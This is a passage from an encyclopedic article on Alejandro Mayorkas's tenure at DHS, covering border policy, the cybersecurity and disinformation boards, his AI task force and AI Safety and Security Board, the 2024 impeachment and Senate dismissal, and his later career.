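Republicans blamed Mayorkas's policies, saying migrants came because they expected officers to release them into the country, where an immigration case could take years. Mayorkas had ended a Trump program that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico, narrowed the priorities for deportation in a 2021 memo, and admitted hundreds of thousands of people on parole. The Washington Times (2024) called the parole powers "legally iffy" and said they simply encouraged people to schedule their arrivals.

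The House Homeland Security Committee's *Startling Stats Factsheet* (2024), issued by the Republican majority, contrasts 10.8 million encounters since the start of fiscal 2021 with about 3 million in the previous four fiscal years. The comparison somewhat overstates a very large rise, because the first total includes Trump's last months in office and many repeat crossings, while the second includes the first months of the pandemic, when travel almost stopped.

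Mayorkas blamed conditions abroad and Congress. He said the world had more displaced people than at any time since the Second World War, and that more than eight million had left Venezuela alone. Encounters on the southern border had nearly doubled from 2018 to 2019, before Biden took office. He argued that American law offered too few legal ways to come and work, with some visa limits unchanged since the 1990s, and that Congress had never paid for enough agents, asylum officers or judges.

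Displacement helps explain the rise, but not the fall in 2024. Venezuela and Haiti were hardly safer in December than in May. The fall followed action by Mexico and then by Biden, who imposed the asylum limits without a new law or extra money. NPR's Steve Inskeep asked why the administration had not done this years earlier. Mayorkas answered that it had first needed agreements with other countries to take people back faster, and that both parties had wanted to keep Title 42. He could have added that courts had blocked a similar asylum ban by Trump in 2018. These are reasonable grounds for some delay, but probably not for waiting more than a year after Title 42 ended.

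Later figures also suggest that policy matters a great deal. Trump went much further than Biden, closing the border to almost all asylum seekers. In December 2025, the Border Patrol made only 6,478 apprehensions on the southern border, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Dec FY26 Border Brief* (2026).

### Cybersecurity and disinformation

In May 2021, three months into Mayorkas's tenure, criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline and interrupted fuel supplies to much of the East Coast. DHS responded with its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. In 2022 it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts who studied major hacks much as crash investigators study air accidents. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. Mayorkas had asked Congress to establish the board in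 law, but Congress did not, so his successors could easily end its work. When DHS dismissed the members in January 2025, they were investigating Chinese hacks of nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, some observers had considered the board one of the few bright spots at the department's cybersecurity agency.

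The Disinformation Governance Board was a failure. Mayorkas confirmed its existence to a House subcommittee on April 27, 2022, and said it would write guidelines for the department's existing work against false information, such as smugglers' claims that the border was open. The board had no power to censor anyone, but its name suggested otherwise, and DHS had published almost nothing about what it would do. Critics called it an attack on free speech, and many of them targeted its director, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. Three weeks later DHS paused the board and Jankowicz resigned. Mayorkas, who had conceded that the department had explained the board badly, abolished it that August.

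### The AI task force

Mayorkas discussed artificial intelligence in a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations on April 21, 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. He opened with a chatbot's one-sentence summary of how threats to the country had changed. He said he was fascinated by the technology's promise, worried about its capacity for error, and "keenly alert to its potential for harm in the hands of an adversary".

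He then announced the department's first AI task force. MeriTalk's *DHS Chief Sets AI Task Force to Evaluate Repercussions* lists its main jobs as finding fentanyl shipments, helping investigators of child sexual abuse, screening cargo for goods made with forced labor, and assessing what AI could do to critical infrastructure. Asked whether the task force would consider AI's possible danger to civilization, Mayorkas said he would "leave the metaphysics to somebody else". The next month, a House subcommittee objected in the House Oversight Committee's *Mayorkas AI Task Force Letter* (2023) that the task force would add to an already fragmented federal approach.

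CBP used AI to spot unusual patterns in vehicles crossing the border, and investigators used it to picture how missing children might look years later. In 2024 DHS tested generative AI for training asylum officers, summarizing investigators' reports and helping towns plan for disasters. It also set out to hire 50 AI specialists.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

In his executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, Biden directed DHS to set up an outside board. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) describes the board's task as advising the secretary on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, which covers 16 sectors, including power, water, banking and transportation. The secretary could appoint up to 35 members and could remove them. The board's duties were "solely advisory", and Mayorkas chaired it without a vote.

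Mayorkas announced the 22 members of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on April 26, 2024, and said he had been personally involved in choosing them. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with executives from an airline, an oil company and a weapons maker. Fewer members came from civil society and research. They included Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, and Rumman Chowdhury, who ran an organization that tests AI systems.

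Mayorkas told reporters on the call that AI could be "an extraordinarily powerful force to improve the efficiency and quality" of essential services, but also warned of "the tremendously debilitating impact its errant use can have", The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder, CEOs of Microsoft, Nvidia* reports. A few days later, he said in a statement from DHS (2024) that AI could expose infrastructure to new kinds of failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks.

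Critics objected that the board let companies advise the government on their own oversight. Creative Collaboration's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru: "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, argued in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that companies selling access to closed models would gain if the board declared that open models, which anyone can download and run, were unsafe. Mayorkas had left out social media companies because he thought their business was not central to the board's work. This excluded Meta, then the leading American developer of open models.

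He replied that it was "very important to bring key developers" onto the board because of their experience and their power over how the technology developed. He told reporters he had "no hesitation" about Altman, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. His reply explained why the board needed the companies' knowledge, but not how it would deal with their interests. The board's rules made the problem worse. Conflict-of-interest laws for government employees did not cover the members, because they served as representatives of their organizations. Mayorkas had also exempted the board from the law that normally requires advisory committees to meet in public, citing the sensitivity of the subject. But the board could not regulate anybody, so the main danger was that it would ask too little of the companies in its advice.

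The board first met in May 2024. Mayorkas said afterwards that members had described civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*.

### The framework and what became of it

On November 14, 2024, nine days after Trump won the presidential election, DHS published the framework it had written with the board. It divides voluntary responsibilities among five groups:

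- **Cloud and computing providers** should vet their suppliers, control access to their systems, protect data centers and report suspicious activity.
- **AI developers** should build in security from the start, test models for dangerous capabilities and bias, and arrange independent assessments of models that pose greater risks to infrastructure.
- **Infrastructure owners and operators** should protect customers' data, tell the public how they use AI, and monitor how systems perform after installing them.
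- **Civil society**, including universities and consumer groups, should help to develop standards and study the effects of AI.
- **Governments** should protect people's rights, support common standards and use AI responsibly themselves.

The framework's main contribution was to define who should do what when several companies share responsibility for one system. A power company may use a model that another firm trained and a third firm hosts, and without clear roles, each could assume that another had checked it. The framework had no penalties for companies that ignored their part, so Mayorkas relied on persuasion. He expected board members to follow the guidelines and persuade others to do the same, and he said in Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* that all 23 members at the time supported them.

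He had long trusted AI companies to cooperate. In November 2023 he told an Axios conference that he had seen "a social consciousness" in them about the technology's risks. Shortly before leaving office, in a Financial Times interview excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *US Homeland Security chief attacks EU effort to police artificial intelligence*, he criticized Europe's "more adversarial" relations with the industry and argued that differences in regulation could leave security gaps.

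Mayorkas said in November 2024 that he hoped the AI board would survive the change of president and that the framework "will endure". On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The same day, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025), the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board from March 7 and also ended the council through which infrastructure companies and the government had discussed security threats. The notice does not mention the framework, which the board was supposed to promote and which companies remained free to follow.

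## The 2024 impeachment, the Senate's dismissal and the years since

The Senate dismissed House Republicans' attempt to remove Mayorkas from office nine days before he announced his AI board. Under the Constitution, the House can impeach, or charge, a federal official by a simple majority. The Senate then holds the trial, and conviction requires two-thirds of the senators present. A convicted official is removed from office, and the Senate can also ban them from holding federal office again. The grounds for impeachment are treason, bribery and "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", a phrase the Constitution does not define.

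The House had impeached a cabinet member only once before. In 1876 it accused William Belknap, President Grant's secretary of war, of taking money in return for an appointment to run the trading post at an Army fort. Belknap resigned shortly before the vote, but the House impeached him unanimously anyway. The Senate decided it could still try him and heard witnesses. A majority voted to convict, but not the required two-thirds. Most of the senators who voted to acquit thought the Senate had no power over someone who had left office.

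### How the case reached the House floor

Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, filed the first resolution to impeach Mayorkas in August 2021, six months into his term. Democrats controlled the House, and the resolution did not advance. Before the 2022 elections, several Republicans backed impeaching him if they won the House. They won a narrow majority, and members filed at least four more resolutions in the first half of 2023, which stalled in committee.

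In November 2023 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, forced the House to take up her resolution to impeach Mayorkas by using a procedure that requires action within days. On November 13 the House voted 209–201 to send the resolution to the Committee on Homeland Security, with eight Republicans joining all the Democrats. Impeachments usually go through the Judiciary Committee. The referral spared Mayorkas an immediate vote on impeachment, but the Homeland Security chairman, Mark Green of Tennessee, had been investigating him since January.

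Green held two impeachment hearings in January 2024. The Republicans called three state attorneys general and two mothers as witnesses. One mother's daughter had been murdered by a teenager who had crossed the border illegally, and the other's had died of fentanyl poisoning. Mayorkas did not testify. In a letter to Green, Mayorkas (2024) wrote that he had agreed to appear and asked for a date that suited both sides, but the committee had asked for written testimony instead. Two days after that request, he wrote, Green announced that every Republican on the committee had already made up their mind.

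The letter arrived on January 30, the day the House Committee on Homeland Security met to debate the charges. In the committee's *Chairman Green* (2024), Green called the letter "inadequate and unbecoming of a Cabinet secretary." Early the next morning, the committee approved two articles of impeachment on a party-line vote.

### Article I: detention and parole

The first article accused Mayorkas of a "willful and systemic refusal to comply with the law". The article, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Impeachment of Alejandro N. Mayorkas, Secretary of the Department of Homeland Security* (2024), relies heavily on the word "shall" in the Immigration and Nationality Act. The act says that the government "shall" detain people who arrive without a clear right to enter while it decides whether to deport them. It uses the same word for people in fast-track deportation, both while officials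 consider their asylum claims and after those claims fail. According to the article, Mayorkas ran a "catch and release scheme" instead.

DHS lawyers replied in a letter to the House Rules Committee (DHS, 2024) that the act also allows release on bond or parole in many cases, and that no secretary had ever been able to detain everyone. When Congress passed the main detention rules in 1996, the government had fewer than 10,000 detention beds and routinely made more than a million apprehensions a year. DHS also cited an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that the Trump administration had released more than 700,000 migrants in its last two years.

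The committee's report conceded that detaining every illegal entrant was "not practically possible". It argued that the department should at least use its limited resources first where the law made detention mandatory. That is a more reasonable position than the article's, but it turns the charge into a complaint about how Mayorkas used the available detention beds. Democrats on the committee wrote in their dissent that he had detained more people than Congress had funded beds for.

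The majority had better evidence on one narrower practice. DHS had released some people under a section of the act that covers those arrested on a warrant, although officers had arrested them without one and issued the warrant afterwards. In March 2023 a federal judge in Florida ruled that this was unlawful and called it "administrative sophistry at its worst". The government's appeal was still pending when the House voted. The ruling was a serious criticism of the department, but it concerned the meaning of the law and did not prove that Mayorkas knew he was breaking it.

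The article also accused Mayorkas of abusing parole, which the law permits "only on a case-by-case basis" for urgent humanitarian reasons or significant public benefit. The charge covered both the parole of people at the border because there was no room to detain them and the programs for Cubans, Ukrainians and other nationalities. DHS answered that officers checked each applicant individually, even when a program was open to a whole group.

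In their dissent, the Democrats pointed out that President Eisenhower had paroled 30,000 Hungarians in the 1950s. That precedent is weak because Congress did not add the case-by-case requirement until 1996. The family reunification programs that Obama started and Trump continued for a time are better precedents. They suggest that Mayorkas was stretching an established practice, although on a far larger scale.

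### The priorities memo and *United States v. Texas*

On September 30, 2021, Mayorkas sent new guidelines to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people inside the country. Because ICE could not deport all of the more than 11 million people living in the US illegally, he told officers to concentrate on threats to national security, threats to public safety and people who had recently crossed the border illegally. He wrote that being in the country illegally "should not alone be the basis" for arresting or deporting someone. Officers also could not rely on a criminal conviction alone. They had to weigh the seriousness of the crime against factors such as the person's age, health and years in the country.

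The House majority said this contradicted another "shall" provision, which requires the government to take certain noncitizens with criminal records into custody when they leave jail or prison. DHS replied that the memo dealt with arrest and removal, not continued detention. That does not answer the objection, since taking someone into custody as they leave prison is an arrest. The department's stronger point was that it had too few officers to arrest everyone the law covered.

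Texas and Louisiana sued, saying that the memo left them to pay for jailing and providing services to people whom ICE should have arrested. A federal judge in Texas struck the memo down in June 2022. A year later, in *United States v. Texas*, the Supreme Court reversed 8–1 because the states lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts had not traditionally ordered the government to make more arrests, and that officials must set priorities because they never have the resources to pursue every violation. The ruling let Mayorkas use the memo again, but the Court took no position on whether it was legal.

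House Republicans built their case for impeachment on this ruling. They argued that because states could not sue, impeachment was "Congress's only viable option" for making the secretary obey the law. Article I quotes Kavanaugh's remark that Congress has "an array of tools" to influence enforcement, but leaves out the examples he gave: oversight, appropriations, legislation and Senate confirmations. Those examples did not include impeachment, although he had raised it at oral argument. The lone dissenter, Justice Samuel Alito, presumed impeachment was among the remaining options.

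In its report, the committee dismissed Kavanaugh's examples as "clearly non-solutions". It had a point about legislation, because a new law would be of little use against an official who ignored the existing one. But the House could still have attached conditions to the department's budget or offered to pay for many more detention beds. Speaker Mike Johnson had also declared the Senate's border bill "dead on arrival" before its text came out.

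### Article II: "operational control"

The second article accused Mayorkas of breaching the public trust, above all by telling Congress that the border was "secure", "closed" and under "operational control". The Secure Fence Act of 2006 defines operational control as "the prevention of all ...", including the entry of terrorists and of drugs and other contraband, so a single unlawful entry is enough to fall short of it.

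At a House Judiciary Committee hearing on April 28, 2022, Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, asked Mayorkas to say under oath, yes or no, whether the department had operational control. "Yes, we do," he answered. Roy then read the definition and asked if he stood by his testimony. "I do," Mayorkas said, and added that he thought the secretary would have said the same in 2019 and 2020. In March 2023 the Border Patrol's chief, Raul Ortiz, told the Homeland Security Committee that the department did not have operational control.

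Later that month Mayorkas told senators that he did not use the act's definition, because no administration had ever met it. He defined operational control as "maximizing the resources that we have to deliver the most effective results". Ortiz said in May that he had been answering a question about the legal definition, and that the Border Patrol had never had that kind of control in his 32 years there.

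Mayorkas's answer to Roy was false by the statutory definition, and he gave it after hearing that definition. DHS argued that Roy had kept interrupting him, which is true but does not explain the second answer. Mayorkas probably did not mean to deceive, since his own department was publishing the number of illegal crossings every month and no member of Congress could have believed it was zero. But the definition he gave in 2023 was so loose that almost any secretary could claim to meet it. Michael Chertoff, the former Republican secretary who had backed his confirmation, had suggested a more useful test in 2016, which was to catch 75% to 80% of those who cross illegally. The department met that test under Mayorkas, by its own estimates.

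"Secure" has no legal definition, so it is hard to prove that a secretary lied by using it. "Closed" is harder to defend, since officers were allowing many asylum seekers in to wait for a hearing.

The rest of the article was a mixture. It said Mayorkas had:

- misled Congress about the vetting of Afghans whom the US evacuated in 2021;
- supported a false story that mounted agents had whipped Haitian migrants;
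- ignored subpoenas and denied records to the department's inspector general;
- abandoned effective policies, including the program that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico.

Mayorkas and his staff replied that the department had given the committee more than 13,000 pages and that he had testified to Congress 27 times, more than any other cabinet member. The committee said that 173 of the items it had requested were still missing in whole or in part. These claims could both be true, because the pages may not have included the ones the committee most wanted. The complaint about abandoned policies was weaker, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that immigration law allowed Mayorkas to end the program in Mexico. The article also blamed him for ending asylum agreements with Central American countries, but the White House had announced on the day he was sworn in that it would end them.

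### High crime or policy dispute

In his letter to Green, Mayorkas left the constitutional argument to scholars and defended his record. He wrote that the administration had removed, returned or expelled more migrants in three years than the previous one had in four. That total includes repeated Title 42 expulsions of the same people, so it reflects the department's workload better than how well it enforced the law. Mayorkas acknowledged "policy disagreements" over immigration and said only Congress could fix the system.

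Many of his defenders were not Democrats. Chertoff urged House Republicans in the *Wall Street Journal* to drop "this impeachment charade". Jonathan Turley, a law professor who had testified for Republicans against impeaching Trump in 2019, said the case had no "cognizable basis". The *Journal*'s conservative editorial board objected that a policy dispute was not a high crime or misdemeanor. Former senior officials from administrations of both parties called impeachment over policy differences "a grave mistake" in the National Immigration Forum's *Opposition to the Impeachment of Secretary Mayorkas Sign-On Letter* (2024).

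The drafting history of the Constitution supported the critics. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason proposed making "maladministration" a ground for impeachment. James Madison objected that such a vague term would let the Senate remove officials at will, and the delegates settled on "high Crimes and Misdemeanors" instead.

The committee's majority answered that an official can be impeached without committing a crime, and that the framers also had in mind abuse of power and breaches of public trust. It quoted the Democrats' own expert witnesses. Deborah Pearlstein, a law professor, had said in 2019 that scholars largely agreed no crime was necessary. Frank Bowman, also a law professor, had written that impeaching cabinet secretaries remained important as "a signal of legislative displeasure" with an administration's staff and policies.

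The majority was right that no crime is necessary, but it still had to show something worse than bad policy. Belknap had been accused of taking money. Pearlstein told the committee she saw no evidence that Mayorkas had acted for his own financial or political benefit, or for a foreign power. The majority therefore had to prove that he had knowingly defied the law. Its evidence included an interview with Rodney Scott, Mayorkas's first Border Patrol chief, who said he had warned Mayorkas that weaker deterrence and more releases would bring more people. If Scott's account is accurate, Mayorkas knew his policies might fail. That is a good reason to criticize his judgment, but it does not show that he thought the policies were illegal.

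### Two votes in the House

The Republican majority was so small that the party could lose only a few votes. On February 6, 2024, three Republicans voted against impeachment: Ken Buck of Colorado, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin and Tom McClintock of California. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, was away for cancer treatment. Al Green, a Texas Democrat recovering from abdominal surgery, came from the hospital in a wheelchair to vote no. His vote tied the count at 215–215, and a tied vote fails.

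Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, then changed his vote from yes to no, making the final count 214–216. Under House rules, only a member on the winning side can ask for a vote to be held again, so the switch allowed him to request another vote on the resolution.

Scalise was back on February 13, and the House impeached Mayorkas by 214 votes to 213. Buck, Gallagher and McClintock voted no again. Two Republicans and two Democrats were absent, three because of delayed flights and one because of COVID-19, so full attendance would probably not have changed the result. A delay of a few weeks might have changed it, because Tom Suozzi, a Democrat, won a special election for a vacant New York seat on the evening of the vote, and one more vote against impeachment would have produced another tie.

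### The Senate's points of order

The House delivered the articles on April 16, and senators took their oaths as jurors the next day. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 of the 100 seats, so Republicans had no realistic chance of getting the 67 votes needed to convict if every senator voted. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, offered Republicans a limited debate before votes to dismiss. Eric Schmitt of Missouri objected and accused him of "setting our Constitution ablaze", according to CBS News' *Senate rejects Mayorkas impeachment charges at trial*.

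Schumer then raised a point of order that Article I did not allege a high crime or misdemeanor. A point of order is a claim that a proceeding breaks the rules or the Constitution, and senators can settle it by a simple majority. Republicans proposed debating in private and repeatedly tried to adjourn until around the end of the month, but lost these votes 49–51, according to Government Executive's *Senate rejects impeachment articles against DHS Secretary Mayorkas* (2024). The Senate upheld Schumer's point of order 51–48, with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, voting "present". It disposed of Article II in the same way, 51–49.

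The senators decided that the charges, even if true, were not grounds for impeachment. They heard no evidence and did not rule on whether Mayorkas had broken the law or misled Congress. Bolton reported in *Senate dismisses second impeachment article* that the Senate had dismissed House charges immediately, without a floor trial or a special committee, for the first time in 225 years.

Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, complained that the Senate had "ignored the directions of the House", OPB (2024) reported. Ted Cruz of Texas said Schumer had offered no argument for why defying immigration law was not a high crime. John Cornyn, also of Texas, asked whether the Senate was setting a precedent for future impeachments, including a president's, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Critics feared that any Senate majority could now protect an official of its own party by declaring the charges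 insufficient before anyone presented evidence.

That is a real danger, and it would be more serious in a case with disputed facts about corruption. But Republicans had tried something similar in January 2021, when 45 senators, including McConnell, backed a point of order that it was unconstitutional to try Trump after he had left office. They were disputing the Senate's power to try a former president, not the seriousness of the charge, but their objection would also have ended the case before senators heard any evidence. The House also set a troubling precedent by showing that a majority of one could impeach a secretary mainly for the way he carried out a president's policies.

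Demands to impeach the head of DHS have since come from the other political side. In July 2026, the group Voto Latino and 50 other organizations called for the impeachment of Markwayne Mullin, who had become secretary that March, over killings they blamed on ICE (García, 2026, *Juicio político a secretario Mullin por asesinatos de ICE*). Those allegations are very different from the ones against Mayorkas, and his case may not have inspired the campaign.

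### Since leaving office

Mayorkas made his first public appearance as a former secretary in March 2025, at Harvard's Institute of Politics. Cottiss and Spenner report in *Former Secretary of Homeland Security Slams Sanctuary Cities as ‘Irresponsible’ at IOP* that he criticized Democratic mayors and governors who refused to hand over immigrants who endangered the public. He asked why a city would release someone who had finished a criminal sentence instead of cooperating with ICE. But he did not endorse letting officers make arrests in doctors' offices and places of worship.

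He also said it would "be a tragedy" if the Trump administration dismantled DHS, and praised the department's civil rights office, which Congress had required. Later that month, the department cut nearly all of the office's staff.

Some of Trump's supporters still wanted Mayorkas prosecuted. According to a hostile opinion column, *Mayorkas to Death Row?* (Coulter, 2025), Trump was asked in the summer of 2025 why Mayorkas had not been arrested and said he would "take a look". The remark does not show that anyone opened an investigation.

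The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, has a profile of Mayorkas that lists artificial intelligence among the fields he led at DHS but doesn't list a title for him at the institute. In fall 2026 he returned to Harvard as a resident fellow at the Institute of Politics, where fellows spend a term working with students. The Harvard Gazette's *IOP announces fall 2026 fellows* also lists Doug Ducey, a former Republican governor of Arizona, in his group.

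Shortly before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Mayorkas told Pazzanese (2026), in *Has Homeland Security kept up with its mission?*, that the country was safer than in 2001 because federal agencies had better tools and worked more closely with one another, with states and cities, and with foreign governments. Foreign terrorists still wanted to enter the country, he said, but from about 2010 the government also had to deal with people already living in the US who had been radicalized by foreign terrorist ideologies, and later with others driven by hatred, political grievances or conspiracy theories.

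Cyberattacks by criminals and hostile governments had added to the danger, as had disinformation. He praised the department's staff but said that rapid advances in technology made their work extraordinarily difficult by also equipping "people with bad intentions". The cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which his pipeline rules and AI board had addressed, was still "in dire need of strengthening".
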